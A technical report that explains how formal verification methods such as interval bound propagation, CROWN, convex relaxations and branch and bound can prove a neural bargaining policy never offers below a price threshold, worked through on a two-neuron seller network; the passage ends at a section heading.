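# Output-range analysis for proving that a neural bargaining policy never offers below a threshold

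## The offer network and the claim to be proved

Output-range analysis takes a set of inputs to a neural network and finds a lower and an upper value such that every output lies between them (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020, *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*). The name dates from 2017. Much of the interest has come from people who build controllers for vehicles and aircraft, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the output means. If the output is a price, the network never offers less than the proved lower limit for inputs in that set.

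A neural bargaining policy is a network that takes the state of a negotiation and returns the next move, such as a price. These networks can be quite small. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which some of the competing hauliers are networks with two layers of 64 units. Each network returns a number between 0 and 1, which a fixed formula converts to a price, with 0 giving the worst deal the haulier may accept and 1 giving its target. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained networks that took only the opponent's latest offer and the time step as inputs when price was the sole issue.

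The networks considered here are feedforward ReLU networks, whose units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The output neuron usually skips this last step. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same situation always produces the same price. The function f from situations to prices is the offer function.

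This report covers only deterministic networks with numeric outputs, which excludes some real policies. Chang's network returns the centre and spread of a probability distribution, from which the agent draws its offer at random. One of the distributions Chang tried, the Cauchy, has heavy tails, so a lower limit on the centre would not by itself limit the offers. Sellers built on large language models are also excluded because they produce text.

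### A network with two hidden neurons

One example is small enough to work through by hand. A seller's network takes two numbers: t, the share of the available time that has elapsed, and b, the buyer's last bid. Both run from 0 to 1. Two hidden neurons compute

z1 = t + b − 1

z2 = t − b

and the output neuron returns the price asked:

f(t, b) = 70 − 20·max(0, z1) − 20·max(0, z2)

So 70 is the opening ask, and each hidden neuron can only lower it.

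| t | b | z1 | z2 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 50 |

At the start of the negotiation t is 0, so z1 = b − 1 and z2 = −b. Neither can be positive, so both ReLUs return zero and the ask is 70 whatever the buyer has bid. At the deadline t is 1, so z1 = b and z2 = 1 − b. Both are at least zero and they add up to 1, so the ask is 70 − 20 = 50 for every bid.

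At half time, the network's ask is 70 when the bid is 0.5, but only 60 when the bid is 0 or 1. No sensible seller would plan to reward the lowest and highest bids equally. Trained networks can have quirks like this, which is one reason to prove a claim about the prices rather than trust the general shape of the policy.

### Reservation value and threshold

A seller's reservation value is the price at which the seller is indifferent between accepting a deal and pursuing the best alternative to one (Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, *reservation point*). Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, use an example from business classes. The seller has to get rid of a 2004 Honda Accord within two hours to buy a new car, and the dealer will give $12,500 for it in trade. The buyer needs a car the same day, has $13,500 from an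 insurance company, and could spend all of it on a Ford in a colour the buyer dislikes. The seller's reservation value is therefore $12,500 and the buyer's is $13,500, which leaves $1,000 for them to divide.

Staying above the reservation value only prevents a loss. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4 played the seller in Shea and Yu's tests, many of its sales brought a payout of zero, meaning the seller would have done as well selling to the dealer. A seller may therefore want a threshold c above the reservation value r, and how far above is a strategic choice. In the two-neuron example, r is 45.

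### What the claim covers

The claim to be proved is a single line:

for every x in X, f(x) ≥ c.

Here x is a situation, X is the input region, and c is the threshold. In the example, x is the pair (t, b) and X contains every pair with both numbers between 0 and 1. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states the general problem in nearly the same form, requiring some number computed from the network's output to stay positive for every input in the region. For a price floor, that number is f(x) − c, and it may also be zero.

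The guarantee covers only situations in X, so it does not hold once the clock runs past the deadline. It also covers only asks. Chang trained a separate network to decide when to accept, so a seller whose asks never drop below 50 could still accept a bid of 30.

Verification tools take the negation of the claim as input. In the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each specification describes a counterexample, which here would be a pair (t, b) in the box with f(t, b) < c. The claim holds if a tool proves that no such pair exists, and fails if the tool finds one. A correct verdict in either direction earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a tool that runs out of time or returns "unknown" scores nothing. The 2026 contest also introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language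 for specifications, which allows several networks in one specification. A single claim could then cover an offer network and an acceptance network together.

### Why testing cannot prove it

Trying many situations and looking at the lowest ask would take much less computation than a proof. An ask below c would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the test covers only some of the infinitely many situations in X.

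If a tester draws a thousand situations at random from the box in the two-neuron example, the lowest ask will typically be a few hundredths above 50. This correctly suggests that the ask never falls below 50. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron that subtracts a further 2,000·max(0, t + b − 1.99) from the ask. The new term is zero except in a small region where t and b are both nearly 1. This region takes up one twenty-thousandth of the box, and at its tip the ask drops from 50 to 30. A thousand random situations will all miss it about 95% of the time. Testing the corners would reveal the drop, but with twenty inputs the box has more than a million corners, and the lowest ask may not be at one of them.

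Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small classifier networks with 206 deliberately planted violations. They kept only violations that strong searches had failed to find, including a gradient-guided search with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 units from inputs that the network handled correctly, with data drawn from the range −1 to 1. Because the training was designed to hide the faults, the result doesn't show how often ordinary policies have them, but it does show that a failed search doesn't prove there are no violations.

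In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra calculated that checking every product of a 27-bit multiplier, at about 16,000 multiplications a second, would take 30,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to reason from its internal structure, which for a neural network is its weights.

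Output range can also be estimated from the network's outputs alone. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) searches the box by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually narrows, and proves that the search converges to the true extremes. After any finite number of steps, however, the lowest value found is a price the network asks somewhere in the box, so it is at or above the true minimum. Proving a floor requires a number at or below that minimum.

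### True minimum and certified bound

Write m for the true minimum, the lowest ask anywhere in X. It exists because f is continuous and the box includes its own edges, as Rojas and colleagues note. Anyone who knew m could settle the claim by comparing it with c, but finding m exactly can take very long for a large network. Most methods settle for a certified bound L, a number that comes with a proof that L ≤ m. If L turns out to be at least c, then for every x in X

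c ≤ L ≤ m ≤ f(x),

and the claim holds, although nobody has found m. In the example, a certified bound of 46 would prove that the seller never asks below 45, even though the lowest real ask is 50. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal make the same observation about ranges in general: one that is too wide still proves safety if it stays clear of the forbidden outputs. A certified bound of 44 would leave the matter open, since it fits a network that does ask 44 and also one that never goes below 50.

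*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every claim it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true claim as true. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound. Testing has this problem because it can miss counterexamples that exist. If a sound method is also complete, it can determine whether any claim is true or false, given enough time.

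A verification method that is sound in theory can still be implemented incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues ran several leading verifiers on their planted violations, and three of the verifiers reported some of the false claims as proved. In two cases, this happened because a shared library mishandled one type of layer, a bug that its developers then fixed.

The network in the proof also differs from the network in use. Szász and colleagues stress that verifiers analyze f in exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. The errors are tiny for a two-neuron seller, but rounding could in principle break a claim with c = 50, which has no margin. A claim with c = 45 has a margin of five units.

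### Settling the example by hand

Each of the network's two ReLUs changes behaviour where its input crosses zero. This happens on the line t + b = 1 for z1 and on the line t = b for z2. These lines are the diagonals of the box and cut it into four triangles. Within each triangle, f is given by a single linear formula.

| Triangle | Positive neurons | Ask | Range of asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (early in the negotiation) | none | 70 | 70 |
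| Top (high bids) | z1 | 90 − 20t − 20b | 50 to 70 |
| Bottom (low bids) | z2 | 70 − 20t + 20b | 50 to 70 |
| Right (late in the negotiation) | z1 and z2 | 90 − 40t | 50 to 70 |

A linear formula on a triangle takes its lowest value at a corner. The corners of these triangles are the four corners of the box and its centre. The ask is 70 at (0, 0), (0, 1) and the centre, and 50 at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the true minimum is 50. The claim is therefore true for c = 45 and c = 50, and false for c = 51.

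That took five evaluations, far fewer than any tester would accept. They amount to a proof only because we know from the weights where f bends and that it is straight everywhere else. This approach is impractical by hand for larger networks, because every extra neuron can double the number of on-off patterns. For a ReLU network of the freight policy's size, with 128 hidden units, the number of conceivable patterns has 39 digits.

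### Other kinds of policy

The simplest case is a seller who asks a single price. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) show how to put a wide class of claims in the same form. They add layers to the network until it outputs a single number, whose minimum must be positive for the claim to hold. They note that this doesn't make the computation easier. It does, however, allow one procedure to be used for every such claim.

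For a buyer, the claim is that the offer never exceeds a ceiling c, so f(x) ≤ c for every x in X. This is equivalent to showing that c − f(x) is never negative. In the used-car exercise, c − f(x) is 13,500 minus the buyer's offer. Any lower bound on c − f(x) gives an upper bound on f(x).

Chang's agents bargain over three issues, and an offer states what share of each the agent keeps. The agent values the shares with weights 1, 2 and 3, so a complete win is worth 6. It is better to put the floor on this total value than on each share. Keeping none of the first issue, half of the second and all of the third is worth 4, which may be acceptable to the agent, but a separate floor on each share would forbid it. One more output neuron, with weights 1, 2 and 3 and a bias of −4, turns the claim "the offer is worth at least 4" into "the neuron's output is never negative". The offers would have to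 come straight from the network, without Chang's random draw.

*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) describes a bargaining network that returns one score for each possible action. Picking the action with the highest score gives a deterministic policy. Because the outputs are scores rather than prices, a lower bound on them doesn't limit the offer, so we divide the possible offers into permitted ones, worth at least c, and forbidden ones, worth less. The policy never makes a forbidden offer if, in every situation, the highest score among the permitted offers exceeds the highest score among the forbidden ones. The difference between those two scores is again a single number, and Bunel and colleagues show how to build the two maxima out of linear layers and ReLUs. The network's inputs are bits, so every real situation is a pattern of 0s and 1s, and a proof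 over the whole box, where each input can take any value from 0 to 1, covers them all.

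## Interval bounds and linear relaxation bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds one layer at a time, so it doesn't need to list the network's linear pieces. For the two-neuron seller, whose true minimum is 50, the simplest method gives a certified lower bound of 30, and the standard improvement on it gives 40. Methods that track how the two neurons depend on each other give the exact 50.

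### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation keeps one interval for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius, written δ here, so that it runs from μ − δ to μ + δ. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias vector β turns these into

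new centre = Wμ + β

new radius = |W|δ

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out because an input can move either way. Moving one input by up to its radius changes the weighted sum by up to the size of the weight times that radius, and in the worst case all the changes push in the same direction.

The ReLU step is simpler. Since max(0, z) never falls as z rises, the method applies it to the two ends of the interval.

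In the seller's network, t and b both have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The centre of z1 = t + b − 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and its radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Likewise, z2 = t − b has centre 0 and radius 1. The two hidden neurons output h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2), and the ask is 70 − 20·h1 − 20·h2.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| z1 and z2 | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
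| h1 and h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Ask | 50 | 20 | 30 to 70 |

The certified bound is therefore 30. It is valid, but it is 20 below the true minimum and too low to prove that the seller never asks less than the reservation value of 45.

The loss occurs entirely in the last step. The earlier intervals are exact, with z1 and z2 each ranging from −1 to 1 and h1 and h2 each ranging from 0 to 1. But an ask of 30 would need h1 and h2 to equal 1 in the same situation. That can't happen, because h1 = 1 only when t = 1 and the buyer's bid b is 1, and h2 = 1 only when t = 1 and b = 0. Separate intervals don't show which values occur together, so the calculation adds the worst case for h1 to the worst case for h2 as if the neurons were independent.

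The same thing happens when a claim compares two outputs, as it does for a policy that scores every offer. Suppose a permitted offer scores h + 1 and a forbidden one scores h, where h is a neuron's output between 0 and 1. Bounding the two scores separately shows only that the permitted score is at least 1 and the forbidden score is at most 1, which allows a tie. Subtracting first gives (h + 1) − h = 1, so the permitted offer always scores higher. Gowal and colleagues do this subtraction inside the network's last linear layer before they compute any bound. Doing so removes the error from that layer but not from earlier ones.

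### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

An interval bound replaces a neuron's dependence on t and b with two numbers. Linear relaxation keeps the bounds as linear formulas in t and b, and substitutes numbers only at the end. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. DeepPoly, an equivalent method, appeared at about the same time.

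CROWN needs to know the limits l and u between which each neuron's input z can lie. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always returns z, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. Either way the neuron is linear over the whole region and causes no error. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses its output between two lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

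The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Any line beneath it would fall below the graph at one end or both. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely.

Both of the seller's hidden neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. It matches the neuron's output at z = −1 and z = 1 and is furthest above it at z = 0, where the line gives 0.5 and the neuron returns 0.

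CROWN then works backwards from the output. Wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient, a lower bound on the ask requires a lower bound on that neuron, so CROWN substitutes the lower line. Wherever the coefficient is negative, it substitutes the upper line. In the seller's network both coefficients are −20, so both neurons get their upper lines:

f = 70 − 20·h1 − 20·h2

≥ 70 − 10(z1 + 1) − 10(z2 + 1)

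= 50 − 10(z1 + z2)

= 60 − 20t

The last line follows because z1 + z2 = (t + b − 1) + (t − b) = 2t − 1. A linear formula takes its lowest value over a box when each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit. Here t = 1 gives a certified bound of 40.

The bound improves on 30 because the bid cancels out. A higher bid raises z1 and lowers z2 by the same amount, and this relationship is included in the formula but not in the intervals. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At t = 1 and b = 0, for example, h2 is 1 and its line is exact, but h1 is 0 and its line gives 0.5, which lowers the bound on the ask by 10. Across the box, 60 − 20t is between 10 and 20 below the real ask.

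With more layers, the same substitution repeats. Replacing the ReLUs of the last hidden layer gives a linear formula in the outputs of the layer before it. CROWN adds up the coefficients that reach each of those neurons, uses the sign of each total to select a line for that neuron, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. The lines in a deep layer require limits l and u for its neurons. CROWN finds these limits by treating each neuron as the output and running the backward substitution from there.

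### Choosing the lower slope

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues instead set α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. On large image classifiers, this let them certify input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

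Minimising the area at one neuron doesn't necessarily give the best bound on the output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treated the slopes as quantities to optimise, a method now known as α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the problem for a lower bound as

maximise over α the minimum over x in X of L(x, α),

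where L(x, α) is the linear formula that backward substitution produces with those slopes. For a fixed α the inner minimum is the easy calculation over the box. The program then computes how the result would change with each slope, moves the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. It may stop at any time, because even a poor α gives a true bound.

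Changing α can't raise the seller's lower bound of 40. Both hidden neurons lower the ask, so the calculation uses only their upper lines, and α doesn't appear in 60 − 20t. Tighter limits can't raise the bound either, because l = −1 and u = 1 are already exact.

It would help if the second neuron raised the ask instead, so that the price was 70 − 20·h1 + 20·h2. The true minimum of this altered network is also 50. Its lower bound uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2:

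f ≥ 70 − 10t − 10b + 20α(t − b)

Zhang and colleagues' rule sets α = 1 because u and |l| are equal, and the formula becomes 70 + 10t − 30b. Its lowest value is 40, at t = 0 and b = 1. As α falls from 1 to 0.5, the bound rises steadily from 40 to 50, and it stays at 50 for every smaller α. Interval propagation also gives 50 for this network, so a linear bound with a badly chosen slope can be worse than an interval bound. A program can compute both and keep the higher one.

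A floor and a ceiling can also need different slopes. For the original seller's highest ask, the signs reverse and only the lower lines matter. Setting both slopes to 1 gives a ceiling of 90, while setting both to 0 gives the exact maximum of 70. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, optimises lower and upper bounds in separate passes, each with its own slopes.

In deeper networks, the slopes also affect the final bound by helping to determine the limits l and u of later neurons. Tighter limits bring the upper lines closer to the ReLUs. Luna's optimiser tries to improve only the output bound, so it may loosen some neurons' limits. To stop looser limits from spreading, Luna keeps the tightest limits it has found so far for each neuron.

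### The single-neuron barrier

CROWN uses one lower line per neuron at a time. A stronger method, the triangle relaxation, uses both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z together with the upper line, so that the three lines enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph when the neuron is considered as a function of z alone. The lowest ask consistent with all the triangles can then be found by solving a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and can be solved exactly by standard software.

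For the seller, the linear program also gives 40. One solution is t = 1 and b = 0.5, which makes z1 and z2 both 0.5. The real neurons then output 0.5 each, so the real ask is 50. The triangles allow each output to be as high as 0.75, which lowers the ask to 70 − 15 − 15 = 40. The two lower sides of the triangle don't raise this bound, because they only limit how small h1 and h2 can be, and the ask is low when h1 and h2 are large.

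Relaxing the two neurons jointly removes the error. Since z1 + z2 = 2t − 1 and z1 − z2 = 2b − 1, both lie between −1 and 1. The pair (z1, z2) therefore stays inside a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), where |z1| + |z2| is at most 1. So h1 + h2 is also at most 1, and the ask is at least 70 − 20 = 50.

This works only if the relaxation starts from the diamond. If it starts from the two intervals alone, the pair could be anywhere in the square from −1 to 1, including the corner where both neurons return 1. The tightest joint relaxation over that square is just the two triangles combined, so the bound is 40 again.

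*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much this kind of loss matters in real networks. The fast methods of the time took shortcuts, so their loose bounds might have come from the shortcuts rather than from the triangles. Salman and colleagues removed the shortcuts by solving linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, then using those limits in a final linear program for the output. This took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines.

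Robust error is the share of test images that a small change to the pixels can make the network misclassify. A verifier with looser bounds certifies fewer images as safe, so it gives a higher upper limit on this error. The table shows robust error results for image classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, tested on MNIST handwritten digits. Some of the exact solver's results are ranges because it sometimes reached its limit of one hour per problem.

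| Training | Largest pixel change | Error by exact solver | Upper limit, best triangle bounds | Upper limit, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the bounds tight | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the normally trained network, the full set of linear programs removed less than half of the excess error, so most of the looseness came from the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and proved that it also applies to methods that solve the dual of the same problem. The size of the gap depends on the network, and training for tight bounds nearly closed it, as the last row shows.

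They also compared the largest pixel change each method could certify as harmless with the smallest harmful change an attack could find. On ten MNIST images, the attack's figure was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified one for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples. This evidence is weaker than the table because an attack can miss the smallest harmful change, but it agrees with the table's results.

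The classifiers in the table are not much larger than the freight hauliers' policies, which have two layers of 64 units. However, the classifiers take 784 inputs per image, while Chang's single-issue bargaining network took only two.

α-CROWN doesn't get past the barrier. Xu and colleagues found that it could beat a linear program, but that program used neuron limits from a cheaper method, which α-CROWN could tighten as it went along. Salman and colleagues' procedure already computes the tightest limits that triangles allow.

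### Relaxations that get past the barrier

The barrier applies to relaxations that use only a neuron's weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but uses the separate inputs that make up z. For the seller, this gives the exact answer.

The triangle's upper line for h1 is (z1 + 1)/2 = (t + b)/2, the average of t and b. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' relaxation gives two limits, h1 ≤ t and h1 ≤ b, so h1 can't exceed the smaller of the two. Similarly, the triangle limits h2 to the average of t and 1 − b, while the tighter relaxation limits it to the smaller of them. Using h1 ≤ b and h2 ≤ 1 − b,

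f ≥ 70 − 20b − 20(1 − b) = 50.

The result depends on which limits are used. With h1 ≤ t and h2 ≤ t, it is 70 − 40t, which falls to 30 at the deadline. A linear program can apply all the limits at once, but backward substitution needs a single upper limit for each neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues developed one algorithm of each kind. The backward version is faster and adapts its choice of limits as it runs. In their tests on image classifiers, even this version did better than the best possible method based on triangles.

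A neuron with 64 inputs, such as one in the second layer of a freight haulier's network, can have about 6 × 10¹⁹ of these limits. The algorithms don't have to list them, because a short calculation finds the one that a proposed solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The relaxation is the tightest possible when the inputs can take any combination of values in a box. The inputs t and b can, but the inputs to a deeper layer are the outputs of earlier neurons, which may depend on one another as h1 and h2 do.

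Multi-neuron relaxations deal with that dependence directly. The first, k-ReLU (2019), places joint limits on groups of up to k unstable neurons. With k = 2, it can use the diamond and prove the seller's floor of 50. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that, on one network, k-ReLU certified 506 input regions and a single-neuron verifier certified 316. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) used faster, approximate calculations of the joint shapes and verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods.

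Grouping unstable neurons doesn't tighten the bounds when a network has only one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example of a network with one unstable neuron that computes the larger of two inputs as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). With both inputs between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and so does k-ReLU for every k. Relaxing the neuron jointly with the stable part of the layer, which passes x2 through unchanged, gives exactly 1. Earlier work had shown that the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this maximum. This matters for bargaining policies that score every possible offer, because proving that they never offer below the threshold means comparing the highest score below it with the highest score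 at or above it.

For a network like the seller's, with one hidden layer and a linear output, relaxing the whole layer jointly always gives the true minimum. Mao and colleagues proved that this is not always true for deeper networks, and checked their proofs in the proof language Lean. In one of their examples, the first hidden layer produces a pair of numbers (u1, u2), and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, but the pair halfway between them, (1, 1), doesn't, and the true minimum is 1. A convex relaxation that contains two points must also contain every point between them, so it includes (1, 1), where the formula gives 0.

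Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the entire network, and solving that relaxation is as hard as finding the true minimum. To be complete, a verifier based on convex relaxation therefore needs another technique as well, such as splitting the problem into cases.

### Comparing the costs

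Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. CROWN takes more because it runs a backward substitution for every layer whose bounds it needs. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that the computation grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. They could still certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

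α-CROWN repeats the CROWN calculation at every optimisation step. LeCates and Wu used 20 steps in their tests. On ordinary processors, Luna averaged 1.4 seconds per problem for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 weights and biases, and 45 seconds for image classifiers with millions. The bounds also depend on the implementation. For the collision-avoidance networks, Luna's output ranges were about 2% narrower on average than those of auto_LiRPA, the standard program for the same method. Luna computes its bounds in rounded arithmetic, as other leading tools do, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

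According to Xu and colleagues, optimising the slopes on a graphics processor can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

Joint limits require more computation because there are so many groups of neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) reduced this computation by applying joint limits to only two or three neurons in one layer and bounding the rest with ordinary single-neuron lines. They chose these neurons by adapting a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since both tasks require finding neurons whose relaxation is too loose.

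For the seller, their method would choose both hidden neurons. It keeps the slopes of the two upper lines and looks for the smallest constant d that makes

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + d

true throughout the box. Adding the two separate upper lines gives d = 1. The method improves on this by checking each on-off combination of the two neurons. If both are on, for example, d must be at least (z1 + z2)/2, which equals t − 0.5 and never exceeds 0.5. The other three combinations also require no more than 0.5. With d = 0.5 the limit becomes h1 + h2 ≤ t, so f ≥ 70 − 20t. This is CROWN's formula raised by 10 everywhere, and its lowest value is 50.

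Shmuel and Katz tested the method in Marabou, a verifier that splits problems into cases when its first bounds are inconclusive. They changed only the method that computes those first bounds. Out of 344 problems about digit classifiers, each with a time limit of just under four hours, Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly, 301 with joint limits on the selected neurons, and 94 with joint limits on nearly all unstable neurons. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the counts were 33, 98 and 0 out of 100. Joint limits on nearly all unstable neurons did best on one type of network, where they solved all 36 problems and the selective method solved 29. DeepPoly alone was faster on dozens of easy problems that didn't need the extra limits.

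| Method | Floor proved for the seller | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 30 | About two runs of the network |
| CROWN | 40 | A backward substitution for each layer |
| α-CROWN | 40 | The CROWN calculation, repeated at each step |
| Triangle relaxation | 40 | A linear program for each bound |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' relaxation | 50 | A search for the limits that matter at each neuron |
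| Joint relaxation of both neurons | 50 | Extra limits for each group of neurons |

For a policy as small as a freight haulier's, one CROWN calculation takes a few million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Running time becomes important when a verifier splits the input region into parts and repeats the calculation on each, possibly thousands of times.

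## Branch and bound

Bounds get tighter as the input region shrinks, because each neuron's input has a narrower range and fewer neurons are unstable. Branch and bound therefore divides the region into parts, computes a bound for each part, and divides again wherever the bound is still too low. For the two-neuron seller, two splits raise the certified bound from CROWN's 40 to the exact minimum of 50.

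### The algorithm

The search keeps a list of parts that together cover the input region X. At the start, the only part is X itself. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the ask over each new part, for example with CROWN.
2. Run the network on some situations in the part, and keep a record of the lowest ask found anywhere so far.
3. Set aside every part whose bound is at least the threshold c.
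4. Choose one of the remaining parts, divide it in two, and return to step 1.

The parts form a tree with X at the root, and the leaves are the parts that the search never divided. Every situation in X belongs to at least one leaf, so the lowest leaf bound is a certified lower bound L for the whole region. The true minimum m lies between L and v, the lowest ask found.

When testing a threshold, branch and bound can stop as soon as L reaches c, which proves the claim, or v falls below c, which refutes it. To find the true minimum, it keeps dividing the part with the lowest bound until v − L is within a chosen tolerance.

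For the seller's network, some threshold questions can be settled without any splitting, before the true minimum is known. CROWN gives L = 40 for the whole box, and one run of the network at the deadline gives v = 50. These two values prove that the network never offers below 40 in the box and refute the same claim for 51. The thresholds 45 and 50 are still open.

### Splitting on neurons

A neuron split divides a part according to the sign of one unstable neuron's input. The neuron is linear on each side, so it no longer causes error. The table shows these splits for the seller, first on z1 = t + b − 1 and then on z2 = t − b.

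| Part | CROWN's formula for the floor | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 60 − 20t | 40 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 60 − 10t + 10b | 50 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 80 − 30t − 10b | 40 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 90 − 20t − 20b | 50 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 90 − 40t | 50 |

When z1 ≤ 0, the first neuron returns 0, and only the second needs its upper line. The bound is then 50, so this part is finished. When z1 ≥ 0, the first neuron returns z1, and the bound is still 40, at t = 1 and b = 1. Splitting this part on z2 leaves no unstable neurons, and both new parts have a bound of 50.

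The three leaves prove that the policy never offers below 45, or even below 50. Since the network outputs 50 at the deadline, the true minimum is exactly 50. The hand calculation needed four triangles, but there are only three leaves here because the left and bottom triangles stay together in the part z1 ≤ 0. In a large network, most of the saved computation comes from finishing parts early, without splitting them further.

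Neuron splitting is a complete method. Once the search has split every unstable neuron in a part, the ask is linear there, and its exact minimum is easy to compute. The search must end because a network has finitely many neurons.

### Splitting on inputs

An input split cuts the range of one input. If the seller's verifier cuts t at 0.5, both z1 and z2 run from −1 to 0.5 in the earlier half. Each neuron's upper line is then (z + 1)/3 instead of (z + 1)/2, so

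f ≥ 70 − (20/3)(z1 + z2 + 2) = 70 − (20/3)(2t + 1).

The lowest value is about 56.7, at t = 0.5. The later half gives only 43.3, so the verifier cuts it again at 0.75.

| Range of t | Range of z1 and z2 | CROWN's bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | 56.7 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 43.3 | 50 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.5 to 0.75 | 52 | 55 |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.25 to 1 | 46 | 50 |

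The leaves are the first, third and fourth rows. Their lowest bound is 46, which again proves the threshold 45.

No number of input splits would prove the threshold 50 with these bounds. At t = 1 and b = 0, the real ask is exactly 50 and z1 is 0. Any box with this corner, however small, contains both positive and negative values of z1, so the upper line is above zero at the corner and the bound is below 50. After eight halvings towards the deadline, the bound is 49.92. Input splitting can therefore get within any tolerance of this minimum, but neuron splitting finds it exactly.

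### When each kind of split pays

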